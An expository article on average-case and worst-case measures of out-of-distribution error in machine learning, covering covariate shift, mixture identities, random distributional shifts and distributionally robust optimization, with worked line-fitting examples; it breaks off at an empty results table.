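# Average-case and worst-case measures of out-of-distribution error

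## What out-of-distribution error is

Out-of-distribution error is the error a learned model makes on inputs that differ statistically, even slightly, from its training data. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns to translate English into French from a large collection of United Nations documents. Its errors on more UN documents are in-distribution, but its errors on users' own requests are out-of-distribution, because those requests have more colloquial phrasing, different word frequencies, and longer or shorter sentences.

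An engineer can estimate in-distribution error by holding back part of the training data and testing on it, but this method does not work for out-of-distribution error. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (Geisa, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) points out that most twentieth-century learning theory covers only the case where training data and later queries share a distribution. The paper's definition of a learning task does not require a shared distribution, so it includes that case as a special case. If the test inputs may be anything at all, no amount of training data helps, so every useful result on the subject assumes something about how the test inputs relate to the training inputs.

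### Squared error under one distribution

Suppose a true rule f*, the target function, assigns an output to every input u. Evaluating f* is slow or expensive, so one fits a model f, an approximation from some class such as straight lines or neural networks of a given shape. The data come from a training distribution ν, a probability distribution over inputs. Draw u₁, …, u_N from ν, look up the true outputs, and choose the f in the class that makes

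(1/N) · Σₙ |f*(uₙ) − f(uₙ)|²

as small as possible. This is fitting by least squares. Squaring makes large misses expensive: a miss of 10 costs as much as a hundred misses of 1. For any fixed f, as N grows, this average settles on the expected squared error under ν:

R(f, ν) = the mean of |f*(u) − f(u)|² over inputs u drawn from ν.

The definition also applies to distributions other than the training distribution ν, so R(f, ν') is the error of the same model on inputs from another distribution ν'. A test distribution is a distribution of inputs on which people later use the model. When the test distribution ν' differs from ν, R(f, ν') is an out-of-distribution error.

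The two numbers can be far apart even in a simple case. Suppose the target is f*(x) = x², the model is a straight line, and ν is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. With unlimited data, least squares gives the line x − 1/6, whose expected squared error under ν is 1/180, or about 0.006. On inputs spread uniformly from 1 to 2, the same line has an error of 241/180, or about 1.34, which is 241 times as large. At x = 2 the line gives 1.83, while the true value is 4. More data from the original interval would not help, because the line is already the best fit there.

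In general, a region of inputs with probability p under ν contributes p times the mean squared error inside it to R(f, ν). If R(f, ν) = ε, the mean squared error inside the region can therefore be as large as ε/p. With ε = 0.01 and p = 0.001, this bound is 10. If the region has probability zero under ν, as the interval from 1 to 2 did, R(f, ν) places no bound on the error there.

### Covariate shift, and changes in the target itself

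The example shows covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes while the target function, here x², stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.) Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), the usual reference for the term, proposes weighting each training example by the ratio of the test density to the training density at that input, so that examples typical of the test distribution count for more. The weights matter when the model class does not contain the target, as when fitting a straight line to x². If the class does contain the target, enough unweighted training data is sufficient to recover it.

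Weighting requires a known test distribution, though, and a training distribution that produces inputs everywhere the test distribution does. On the interval from 1 to 2, there would have been no training examples to weight.

The target function f* can also change. Arjovsky mentions a tool for users whose preferences vary over time. The same person may rate the same film differently next year, and a model that predicted the old rating correctly would then be wrong, even on an input well represented in its training data. Better coverage of the input space would not fix this error. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls a change in the relation between inputs and outputs "concept shift" and notes that some authors prefer "drift".

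The two kinds of change are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of concept shift is not well defined when some test inputs lie where the training distribution puts no probability, because the training distribution fixes no input-output relation there. They instead compare the outputs at each test input with the outputs at nearby training inputs, using a matching that moves probability mass as little as possible, with a small penalty that makes the matching unique.

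In scientific computing the difficulty mostly goes away, because a differential equation defines the output for every admissible input, including inputs nobody has tried, and the equation doesn't change over time. *Learning where to learn* (Guerra, Nelsen and Yang, 2025) assumes a single target function f* and an oracle, in practice usually a numerical solver, that returns f*(u) for any input u. Covariate shift is then the only kind of shift left. Average-case and worst-case error are also easiest to compare in this setting, since f* is the same for every test distribution.

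### A case where the experimenter picks the inputs

Their first example is electrical impedance tomography, which images the inside of a body from measurements at its surface. An experimenter applies patterns of voltage along the boundary and records the resulting currents. The currents depend on the conductivity at each point inside the body, and the task is to infer that conductivity from the voltages and currents. A neural network can learn to do this from simulated examples.

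The inputs here are functions, since a voltage pattern assigns a value to every point of the boundary. The output is also a function, which assigns a conductivity to every point inside. A map from functions to functions is called an operator, and fitting one to examples is called operator learning.

An experimenter can choose the voltages applied to a body, and therefore the distribution of training voltages, but not the body's conductivity. Guerra and colleagues tested how much the choice of distribution matters. They trained four networks of the same design on cosine-wave voltage patterns, each with frequencies ω from a different narrow band of the same width. Each network got 4,096 training samples, and each sample held 100 pairs of voltage and current patterns for one conductivity. The group then tested all four networks on waves from the whole range, π/2 to 7π, which is thirteen times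 as wide as any one band. The errors below are relative, calculated as the total absolute difference between predicted and true conductivity divided by the total true conductivity.

| Training band for ω | Error on voltages from the training band | Error on voltages from the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| π/2 to π | 3.4% | 79.6% |
| 7π/2 to 4π | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| 5π to 11π/2 | 2.1% | 6.6% |
| 13π/2 to 7π | 1.7% | 13.2% |

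The network trained on the lowest frequencies did well on its own band but was close to useless on the full range. The one trained on the highest frequencies had the lowest in-distribution error of the four but twice the out-of-distribution error of the network trained on 5π to 11π/2, so choosing a network by in-distribution error would have meant choosing the wrong one. With only one network per band, the small gap between 7.8% and 6.6% could easily be due to chance variation in training, but the jump from 3.4% to 79.6% is hard to explain that way.

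This is a case of covariate shift, because the physics and the distribution of conductivities were the same in every run. It is an unusually favourable case because the person training the network could have chosen other voltages, whereas much of machine learning relies on whatever data somebody happened to collect.

### When nobody knows the test distribution

The tomography test used one known test distribution, with frequencies spread evenly over the full range. Often the person training a model does not yet know which distribution or distributions of inputs the model will be used on.

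One way to express this is to assume only that the test distribution belongs to a specified set, without assigning probabilities to the distributions in it. This suits situations with an opponent, because there are no good grounds for assigning probabilities to what an opponent will do. In Arjovsky's example, an attacker alters images slightly to fool a classifier, and each permitted way of altering them gives one possible test distribution.

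The alternative is to treat the test distribution as random, drawn from a probability distribution Q over distributions of inputs. For example, the test inputs might follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, where m is drawn once from the standard normal distribution. Each m gives a different test distribution, and the distribution of m determines how likely each one is.

This way of thinking goes back to work on "learning to learn". *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) assumes that a learner faces a stream of related problems. A task, in Baxter's terms, is a probability distribution over input-output pairs, such as telling one person's face from everybody else's. An environment is the set of all such tasks together with a distribution Q over them, which determines how likely each task is to come up. Q might concentrate on face recognition in one environment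 and on handwritten characters in another. The learner gets its data by sampling n tasks from Q and then m examples from each task.

Baxter wanted to find a good class of models, from which a learner could pick a new model for each task after seeing some examples of it, rather than a single model that works for every task. Baxter therefore measured the success of a class by the error of its best model on each task, averaged over tasks drawn from Q.

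Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit Baxter with the two-stage model and apply it to a harder situation, in which a new task comes with inputs but no outputs. Their motivating example is flow cytometry, which measures physical and chemical attributes of individual cells in a sample such as blood. Before a pathologist can diagnose leukaemia, the lymphocytes must be separated from the other cells. In clinical practice, experts do this by hand, drawing boundaries on a series of scatter plots. Each patient's cells follow a somewhat different distribution, but patients have a good deal in common because most cell types are reliably high or low on most attributes. It is therefore reasonable to treat patients as draws from a single distribution over patients. Past patients, whose cells experts have already sorted, supply the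 training distributions, and the next patient is a new draw.

Their predictor takes both the cell and the patient's whole unsorted sample as input, so it can adjust to the patient without labels. They judge it by its average error over patients drawn from the law. Problems like this, where the model must work on a source of data (a "domain") absent from training, are called domain generalization. In domain adaptation, by contrast, samples from the test domain are available during training. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places the method of Blanchard and colleagues between the two because it uses unlabelled inputs from the new domain once they arrive.

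Both formulations are broader than covariate shift, since a draw from the law may change the relation between inputs and outputs as well as the inputs. Guerra and colleagues also use a random draw, but in a narrower setting. Their Q produces only distributions of inputs, the target function is fixed, and one model f must serve for every draw, with no refitting and no extra information about which distribution was drawn. Their setting is less restrictive about training, because the experimenter in *Learning where to learn* can choose any training distribution ν, whereas Baxter's training tasks and the past patients in the cytometry problem come from Q.

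Given a law Q, we can measure the average of R(f, ν') over ν' drawn from Q. Given only a set, we can measure the largest value of R(f, ν') over its members. Arjovsky describes both options and works mostly with the worst case, an approach the thesis traces to Abraham Wald in 1945. Guerra and colleagues choose the average and name worst-case analysis as an alternative. We can also apply both measures to the same model, and they may give conflicting results. Baxter had already remarked that a model with good average performance over tasks can still perform very badly on some of them.

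## The average-case measure and why it is linear

The average-case error of a model is an average of averages. For a fixed model f and a law Q, one could compute it by brute force:

1. Draw a test distribution ν' from Q.
2. Draw an input u from ν' and record the squared error |f*(u) − f(u)|².
3. Repeat step 2 many times with the same ν' and average the records. The result approaches R(f, ν').
4. Return to step 1 for a fresh ν', and after many rounds average the results of step 3.

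With unlimited repetition, the final number is

A_Q(f) = the mean of R(f, ν') over test distributions ν' drawn from Q.

Guerra and colleagues write this as a double expectation and call it "average-case accuracy", although a smaller value means a better model.

Often Q is just a finite list of test distributions ν'₁, …, ν'_K with weights w₁, …, w_K that add up to 1. If e_k is the model's error on ν'_k, then

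A_Q(f) = Σ w_k e_k.

The line fitted to x² earlier, x − 1/6, had an error of 1/180 on [0,1] and 241/180 on [1,2]. If the test distribution is uniform on [0,1] with probability 0.9 and uniform on [1,2] with probability 0.1, the average-case error is 0.9 × 1/180 + 0.1 × 241/180 = 25/180, or about 0.139, and 96% of it comes from [1,2].

### One distribution in place of many

If someone follows steps 1 and 2 but forgets which ν' the input came from, the input still follows a definite distribution, the test mixture ν_Q. In the two-interval example, this mixture has density 0.9 on [0,1] and 0.1 on [1,2].

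The average-case error equals the ordinary error on this one distribution. To see why, write g(u) for the squared error |f*(u) − f(u)|² and p_k for the density of ν'_k. Then

A_Q(f) = Σ w_k ∫ g(u) p_k(u) du = ∫ g(u) [Σ w_k p_k(u)] du = R(f, ν_Q).

The only step is to move the sum inside the integral, where the bracketed expression is the density of the mixture. When Q ranges over infinitely many distributions, the sum becomes an integral and the step is to exchange two integrals. Guerra and colleagues justify the exchange by Fubini's theorem. Since g is never negative, the exchange is valid even when both sides are infinite.

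The argument holds only if g is the same function for every ν', so it fails for the cytometry predictor of Blanchard and colleagues, which adjusts to each patient. It still works when the target function varies with the test distribution, provided we mix distributions of input-output pairs instead of distributions of inputs.

Some people prefer to report the root of the mean squared error, because it has the same units as the output. The result then depends on whether they take the root before or after averaging. For the line x − 1/6, the roots on the two intervals are 0.075 and 1.157, and their weighted average is 0.183, but the root of the error on the mixture is 0.373. In their function-fitting experiments, Guerra and colleagues take the root last. They divide A_Q(f) by the average-case error of a model that always outputs zero, then take the square root of the ratio, so the identity applies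 to both the numerator and the denominator.

### What "linear" refers to

Take two laws, Q and Q', and blend them: with probability 1 − t draw the test distribution from Q, and with probability t draw it from Q'. The average-case error of a fixed model under the blend is

(1 − t) · A_Q(f) + t · A_Q'(f).

In the finite case, linearity in Q means that the weights w_k multiply the errors, so when the weights change, the measure can be recalculated without evaluating the model or the target function again. For example, if the two intervals become equally likely, the error of x − 1/6 is (1/180 + 241/180)/2 = 121/180, or about 0.672. This saves substantial computation when each value of f* requires a run of a numerical solver. Guerra and colleagues give two reasons for choosing the average: its linearity in Q helps in developing algorithms, and it is more natural for learning from finite samples.

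The measure is not linear in the model. Suppose one model is too high by 1 at every input and another is too low by 1. Each has an average-case error of 1, but the model halfway between them has an error of 0.

The average-case measure is not linear in the training distribution either. If the intervals [0,1] and [1,2] remain equally likely at test time, training on [0,1] gives the line x − 1/6, with an average-case error of 0.672. Training on [1,2] gives 3x − 13/6, which has the same error by symmetry. An even blend of the two training distributions is uniform on [0,2] and gives the line 2x − 2/3, whose error is 16/180, or about 0.089. If the measure were linear in the training distribution, this error would also be 0.672. The training distribution affects the error only through the fitted model, and Guerra and colleagues warn that this dependence can be highly nonlinear.

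### Gaussian test distributions with a random mean

The following example illustrates the identity with infinitely many test distributions. Suppose the model's error at input u equals u, as when the target is f*(u) = u and the model always outputs zero. Each test distribution is again N(m, 1), the normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, and m is drawn from N(0, 1).

The error on one test distribution is the mean of u², which is m² + 1. The mean of m² is 1, so the average-case error is 2. An input from the mixture is m plus an independent standard normal variable, so the mixture is N(0, 2), and the mean of u² under it is also 2.

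The worst-case error over all the distributions N(m, 1) is infinite, since m² + 1 has no upper limit. The average is finite because large values of m are rare. Only about one draw in 370 has m beyond ±3, where the error is above 10, and these draws contribute only about 0.03 to the average of 2.

Because A_Q(f) depends on Q only through the mixture, any two laws with the same mixture get the same score, however differently they spread the error over individual test distributions. Here are three laws whose mixture is N(0, 2):

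| How the test distribution arises | Error on one draw | Average-case error | Chance that the error on one draw exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always N(0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| N(m, 1), with m from N(0, 1) | m² + 1 | 2 | 4.6% |
| A single repeated input u, with u from N(0, 2) | u² | 2 | 11.4% |

Someone who will use the model on hundreds of draws may not care which law is true, since the total error will be about the same. But a user who gets only one draw should care a good deal, and needs a measure that responds to spread.

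### Where Q comes from

One objection is that nobody knows Q. Arjovsky grants that averaging over a prior on test environments "would make perfect sense" if one had the prior, but doubts that people often do. They may know that some environments are more likely than others but be unable to express this as a probability distribution they can compute with. Even with a perfect prior, Arjovsky adds, the integrals needed to minimise the average would often be intractable.

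Part of the answer is that one can sample Q without writing it down. In the cytometry problem, the past patients are already such a sample. Guerra and colleagues note that their method needs only samples from Q. Sampling also avoids much of the difficulty of computing integrals, though it introduces some sampling error. To estimate A_Q(f) for a given model, one draws test distributions from Q, draws inputs from each, and averages the model's error over them.

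Arjovsky discusses the case where the training distributions are drawn from the same law as the test distributions and nothing else is known about that law. Minimising the error on the pooled training data is then asymptotically the best way to make the average-case error small because, by the mixture identity, equal amounts of data from many draws of Q amount to data from ν_Q. But Arjovsky thinks both conditions usually fail. Training and test environments often do not come from one law, and people often know a lot about how environments are related, which pooling ignores.

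Past records are also no use for a new deployment, which has none, so somebody has to choose Q. The function-fitting experiments of Guerra and colleagues use a law with ten Gaussian test distributions, whose means and covariances were generated at random and then fixed. One of their physics experiments uses three test distributions with equal weights. These laws do not describe any population of users. The experiments are evidence about how well one can do with a given Q, but they do not answer Arjovsky's question about how to find one.

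### What a wrong Q costs

If the true weights are w'_k instead of w_k, the average-case error of a fixed model changes by exactly

Σ (w'_k − w_k) e_k.

In the two-interval example, if the interval [1,2] has probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the error of x − 1/6 rises by 0.1 × (241 − 1)/180, from 0.139 to 0.272. If the errors e_k were all equal, a mistake in the weights would make no difference, because the changes in the weights add to zero. So someone unsure about Q can tell how much the uncertainty matters from how unequal the errors are.

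This works only for distributions that are on the list. Suppose that inputs uniform on [2,3] also occur, with probability 0.01, but were left off the list. The line x − 1/6 has an error of about 17.3 on them. Including them raises the average-case error from 0.139 to 0.311, an increase that nobody could have calculated from the original e_k.

A wrong Q can also lead someone to pick the wrong model. If every model's error under the wrong law is within δ of its error under the true law, then the model that is best under the wrong law has a true error at most 2δ above the lowest in the class. This is because switching to the true law can raise the chosen model's error by at most δ and lower any other model's error by at most δ.

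Some mistakes about Q don't affect the average-case error because they don't change the mixture. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. Guerra and colleagues prove that this distance is never larger between two mixtures than between the laws behind them. It can be much smaller. For example, the law that always returns N(0, 2) and the law that returns N(m, 1) with random m are about 1.08 apart in root-mean-square distance, but their mixtures are identical, so both laws give every model the same average-case error.

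### Shifts made of many small random changes

Another reply to the objection is to derive Q from a theory of how shifts arise. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, consider differences between datasets that have no single cause. Their example is a replication study in which a second team follows the original protocol as closely as it can, but many small unintended deviations still occur. They call such shifts dense because every part of the distribution changes slightly. Covariate shift is sparse in their terms because it leaves the relation between inputs and outputs unchanged.

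Their model, which goes back to the same pair's *Calibrated inference* (2022), starts from a base distribution over input-output pairs. It divides the space of pairs into M cells of equal probability, multiplies each cell's probability by an independent positive random weight, and rescales so that the total is 1. The resulting distribution is random, and Q is its law. If the weights average 1, a single number measures the strength of the shift, δ² = (variance of the weights)/M.

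As the cells become finer, a central limit theorem applies to the distributions themselves. For any quantity with finite variance that depends on the input and output, the difference between its means under the perturbed and base distributions is approximately normal, with variance δ² times the variance of the quantity. Because δ² is the same for every quantity, one can estimate it from the inputs, which are usually available at a new site, and use it to predict how far the unseen outputs have moved.

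The recipe treats all cells alike, so the perturbed distributions average out to the base distribution, which is therefore the test mixture. If the training data also come from the base distribution, the average-case error of a fixed model equals its in-distribution error. The interesting part is the scatter around that average, which the theorem describes and A_Q(f) leaves out, so work on these models concentrates on intervals. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (2022), for example, gives confidence intervals that are valid on average over both the sampling and the random perturbation.

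Jeong and Rothenhäusler support the model with measurements of gene activity in 44 human tissues from 450 donors. They picked 1,000 pairs of genes at random, computed how strongly each pair varies together in each tissue, and plotted the results for one tissue against those for another. For some pairs of tissues, the points fell close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.708 in one case, while another pair of tissues had an R² of 0.017. The model predicts a straight-line pattern when two tissues share some of their random perturbations and a shapeless cloud when they do not. Because it allows any degree of correlation, these R² values are a weak test. The differences between tissues are a better test, and they closely followed a normal distribution, as the theorem requires.

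They then approximated the brain cortex by a weighted combination of four other tissues. The weights were 0.785 for the frontal cortex, 0.169 for the cerebellum, and 0.046 and almost exactly zero for two kinds of fat tissue. These weights make biological sense, though any reasonable measure of similarity would probably have ranked the tissues the same way.

The other test, which is closer to ordinary machine learning, used a model trained to predict income from US census data. The training data started with Californians and added more and more people from Puerto Rico, and the model was tested on other states. With every person weighted equally, or with individuals weighted by the usual correction for covariate shift, the error for Texas fell at first and then rose as the Puerto Rican data came to dominate. With one weight for each source, chosen by matching the target state's mix of about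 500 occupations, the error stayed low. For Washington state, this method gave Puerto Rico a weight near zero. The results show that weighting whole sources can beat weighting individuals, but they do not show that states differ at random, since weighting by source can be justified in other ways.

### Later tests of the random-shift model

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) ran a larger test, using two projects in which many laboratories had repeated the same psychology experiments. Together the projects included 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, the paper used the full results from one site and only the participants' background data from the second to build an interval meant to contain the second site's result 95% of the time.

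Intervals that assumed no shift or corrected only for covariate shift contained the result too rarely. Following the random-shift model, the group then allowed the relation between background and outcome to shift by as much as the background data had shifted, with both shifts measured on a standardised scale. These intervals reached 95% coverage in most cases. Worst-case intervals, which allow for the most damaging shift of a given size, also reached it but were much wider, even though the group had used the data to set the size of the shift. A worst-case choice of test distribution is therefore a poor description of how results differ between laboratories trying to run the same study. Jin and colleagues limit the claim to such cases, and say the random-shift assumption may not be appropriate if one study recruits students and the next recruits only middle-aged people.

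Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, deal with that problem by allowing a systematic shift in some inputs with a random shift on top. They tried the idea on three collections of data:

- In one of the two psychology projects from the earlier test, where the organisers had invited sites likely to reproduce the original findings, treating the shift as purely random cut the error by up to 40% on one hypothesis, compared with a standard method for covariate shift.
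- In a project whose authors had deliberately chosen sites that differed, the combined method was usually the most accurate. The purely random version did nearly as well, which surprised Jin and Rothenhäusler.
- In census data, where the task was to estimate the share of people in a state earning over $50,000, both versions beat the standard methods. But their 95% intervals still missed too often for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee.

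The census result matters most for anyone hoping to use the model widely, because nobody designed the differences between states or tried to keep them small. Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that outcomes there may shift more than inputs do, which would violate the assumption that a single δ² governs both. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025), which extends the model to data that drift over time, also calls the random-shift assumption strong. The evidence is also less independent than one might expect from the number of datasets, because Rothenhäusler co-authored the original model and both later tests.

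Whatever the value of δ², random weights only rescale probability that is already there. If the base distribution is uniform on [0,1], no perturbation can produce an input of 1.5, where the line x − 1/6 is badly wrong. Similarly, small random changes to the lowest band of voltage frequencies in the tomography experiment would not produce the higher frequencies on which that network failed. For such shifts, Q has to come from records of past use or from someone's decision about which inputs the model should handle.

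## The worst-case measure and how its answers differ

To compute an average-case error, someone has to decide which test distributions are possible and how probable each one is. The worst-case error needs only the list of possible distributions. If a model has errors e₁, …, e_K on a finite list, then

S(f) = max(e₁, …, e_K).

In the two-interval example, the line x − 1/6 has a worst-case error of 241/180, or about 1.34, which is its error on [1,2]. S is the same whether [1,2] comes up half the time or once in a million draws. It falls to 1/180 only if we remove [1,2] from the list.

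The worst-case error S is therefore not linear in the law Q. Suppose one law always returns the uniform distribution on [0,1] and another always returns the uniform distribution on [1,2]. If we blend them, the average-case error rises linearly from 0.006 to 1.34 as the second law's weight goes from 0 to 1, but the worst-case error jumps to 1.34 as soon as the second law has any weight.

An average never exceeds its largest term, so A_Q(f) ≤ S(f) for every probability law Q over the list. The two are equal when Q puts all its weight on the worst distribution. S(f) is therefore the largest average-case error any choice of weights can produce, and most methods for minimising S rely on this fact.

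### From a short list to every possible input

The set of test distributions can also be infinite. A common choice is every distribution within a distance r of some reference, usually the training distribution. Arjovsky derives such a set from attacks on image classifiers. If an attacker can move each input by less than r, the altered inputs follow a distribution within Wasserstein distance r of the original one.

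The converse does not hold, because the Wasserstein distance limits only the average movement. If the reference is the uniform distribution on [0,1], r = 0.1 and all inputs must stay inside [0,2], an adversary could shift every input by 0.1. Moving the top 9.5% of the inputs to x = 2 and leaving the rest alone does far more damage. The average movement is still about 0.1, but the error of x − 1/6 rises from 0.006 to about 0.45.

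When the input space is unbounded, S depends on how one measures distance. In the shifted-Gaussian example, the squared error at input u is u². If r limits the average movement, the adversary can start from N(0, 1) and move a fraction r/L of the probability by a distance L. This raises the mean squared error by roughly rL, and L has no upper limit, so S is infinite for every r above zero. If r instead limits the root-mean-square movement, long moves count for more, and S is (1 + r)², which the adversary reaches by multiplying every input by 1 + r.

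The widest set contains every distribution on the input space, including those that always return the same input. S is then the largest squared error at any input, because no mean squared error can exceed it and a distribution that always returns the worst input attains it. For x − 1/6 on [0,2], this is 169/36, or about 4.69, at x = 2. Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, point out that one generally cannot minimise this quantity from data without the output for every possible input.

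Loukas and colleagues therefore exclude distributions that concentrate on too few inputs. Their set contains every distribution whose entropy, a measure of spread, is within γ of the uniform distribution's. On [0,2], setting γ = log 2 admits the uniform distribution on any region of total length 1, such as [0,1] or [1,2], but excludes a single repeated input. As γ grows, S approaches the largest error at any input. For classifiers, where each answer is either right or wrong, they prove that uniform training data give the best worst-case guarantee. The proof assumes that training would reach the same error rate on any training distribution, which is rarely true in practice.

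### The two-interval example in full

Suppose again that the test distribution is uniform on [0,1] with probability 0.9 and uniform on [1,2] with probability 0.1, and that we can approximate x² only with straight lines.

Because the average-case error equals the error on the test mixture, least squares on that mixture gives the line with the lowest average. Under the mixture, x has mean 0.6, x² has mean 8/15 and x³ has mean 0.6. The slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x:

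(0.6 − 0.6 × 8/15) / (8/15 − 0.6²) = 21/13.

The intercept is 8/15 − 0.6 × 21/13 = −17/39. The line y = 21x/13 − 17/39 has an error of 0.0386 on [0,1] and 0.2851 on [1,2], so its average-case error is 0.0632.

The line y = 2x − 2/3 has the lowest worst-case error. Its deviation from the target is x² − 2x + 2/3 = (x − 1)² − 1/3, which is symmetric about x = 1, so the error is the same on both intervals, 4/45 or 0.0889. No other line does better, because 2x − 2/3 is also the least-squares line when the intervals have equal weights, which makes 4/45 the lowest possible equal-weight average. A line with an error below 4/45 on both intervals would have a lower average than that, so no such line exists.

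If every distribution on [0,2] is possible, the best line is 2x − 1/2, which is never more than 1/2 away from x².

| Line | Error on [0,1] | Error on [1,2] | Average, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Larger of the two errors | Largest squared error at any input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1/6 | 0.0056 | 1.3389 | 0.1389 | 1.3389 | 4.69 |
| 21x/13 − 17/39 | 0.0386 | 0.2851 | 0.0632 | 0.2851 | 1.45 |
| 2x − 2/3 | 0.0889 | 0.0889 | 0.0889 | 0.0889 | 0.44 |
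| 2x − 1/2 | 0.1167 | 0.1167 | 0.1167 | 0.1167 | 0.25 |

Switching from the average-optimal line to 2x − 2/3 multiplies the error on [0,1] by 2.3 and reduces the error on [1,2] to less than a third. At the stated weights, the average error rises by 41%, but 2x − 2/3 has the lower average once the probability of [1,2] exceeds about 0.204. An engineer who thinks this probability could be at least twice the stated 0.1 might therefore prefer 2x − 2/3 even if only the average matters.

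### Distributionally robust optimization as a game

Minimising S(f) over models is called distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Since S(f) is the largest average over all choices of weights, one can treat the problem as a game in which a learner picks a model to make the weighted error small and an adversary picks the weights to make it large. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) sets up such a game for covariate shift. The adversary reweights the training examples within limits that the user sets from knowledge of how the test population might change, for instance in its ratio of men to women.

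Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give the adversary one weight per group of examples. Their set of test distributions contains every mixture of the groups. The error on a mixture is a weighted average of the group errors, so the largest value always occurs on a single group, and S is again the maximum over a finite list. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished model does not use the labels. Their algorithm works as follows:

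1. Start with some model and some set of group weights that add up to 1.
2. Draw an example from one of the groups and compute the model's loss on it.
3. Multiply that group's weight by the exponential of a small constant times the loss, then rescale all the weights so that they again add up to 1.
4. Change the model's parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on the example. The size of the change is proportional to the group's weight.
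5. Return to step 2.

Groups with high losses gain weight, so they have more influence on later changes to the model. In an idealised version of the two-interval example, the learner refits the line completely after each change of weights. With weights of 0.9 on [0,1] and 0.1 on [1,2], the errors are 0.0386 and 0.2851. Applying step 3 to both intervals, with its constant set to 1, raises the weight of [1,2] to 0.124. The new line fits [1,2] a little better, but still worse than [0,1], so the weight rises again. The process stops at equal weights, where both errors are 0.0889 and the adversary cannot raise the weighted error by changing the weights again.

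If the adversary put all the weight on whichever interval had the larger error, instead of changing the weights gradually, the learner would alternate forever between x − 1/6 and 3x − 13/6. Sagawa and colleagues saw instability in some settings with an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at each step. For convex losses, they prove that if one averages the parameters over all T steps, the gap between their own algorithm's worst-case error and the lowest possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

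### The least favourable mixture

In the example, the worst-case solution was also the average-case solution for equal weights. The equal weights are a result of the symmetry between the intervals, but the link itself is general. Sagawa and colleagues state it with these conditions:

- The loss on each example is continuous and convex in the model's parameters. Convexity means that a model halfway between two others has a loss no higher than the average of theirs.
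- The set of permitted parameters is convex and compact, which for a finite number of parameters means closed and bounded.
- The set of test distributions is convex and compact too, so that it contains every mixture of its members.

The worst-case solution then also minimises the ordinary expected error for some distribution in the set. This distribution is the least favourable mixture, because its lowest achievable error is higher than that of any other mixture in the set. In the two-interval example, the lowest achievable error is 0.0056 when all the weight is on [0,1] and 0.0632 when [1,2] has weight 0.1. It reaches 0.0889 at equal weights, then falls as [1,2] gets more weight.

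The case of two groups shows why convexity matters. Each model can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its errors on the two groups. Minimising a weighted average of the errors means sliding a straight line towards the origin, at a slope set by the weights, until it touches the last of the points. With convex losses, the lower-left edge of the cloud of points bulges towards the origin everywhere, so some slope touches it at any given place, including where the larger error is smallest. Without convexity, the edge can have a dent, and no choice of weights reaches the points inside it.

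Guerra and colleagues contrast DRO, which changes what training minimises, with their own approach, which changes the distribution of the training data. The difference is smaller in convex problems, where ordinary training on the least favourable mixture would solve the worst-case problem. But finding that mixture generally requires solving the worst-case problem first.

An infinite set of distributions may have no least favourable mixture. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, illustrate the problem with the set of all normal distributions N(m, 1). Mixtures that spread m evenly over wider and wider ranges do not approach any distribution, because no uniform distribution exists on the whole real line. They exclude such cases by requiring that, for any small ε, some bounded region contains at least 1 − ε of the probability under every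 distribution in the set. Sets of image distributions meet this requirement because pixel values have fixed limits.

### What happens with neural networks

The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the worst-case solution may not minimise the average loss on a least favourable mixture. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points in which the worst-case solution has a loss of 0.6 on its worse point, while minimising the average loss under any weighting of the points gives a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of them.

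Słowik and Bottou prove a weaker result: at any local minimum of the worst-case loss where the group losses are differentiable, the loss on some mixture of the groups has zero gradient. If no mixture had zero gradient, a small step in some direction would reduce the loss on every group. That step would also reduce the largest loss, so the point could not be a local minimum.

But a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum of the mixture's loss. In their example, one parameter w determines the losses tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w) on two groups, apart from a tiny extra term. The larger of the two losses is smallest at w = 0, where both are 0.762. But w = 0 is a local maximum of the equal mixture's loss. Moving to w = 1 reduces the average to 0.482 but raises the first group's loss to 0.964, so minimising the average would move w away from the worst-case solution.

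Słowik and Bottou suspect that this rarely matters for very large networks, because the loss along their training paths is almost flat except in a few directions, where it curves upwards. They say that a definite claim would need more evidence.

Large networks raise a more practical problem because they can fit every training example. Every group's loss is then close to zero, so it makes little difference whether training minimises the average or the maximum. Sagawa and colleagues saw this with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up only 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. Ordinary training and DRO both reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on every group, but only 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group. When a much stronger penalty on large parameters kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, worst-group test accuracy rose to 86.7% for DRO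 and fell slightly, to 37.8%, for ordinary training.

Their fullest comparison included a third method, which samples every group equally often and so minimises an average that weights every group equally. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy. In Waterbirds, the network must distinguish waterbirds from land birds, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird against a land background. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" misleadingly suggest a contradiction.

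| Data | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
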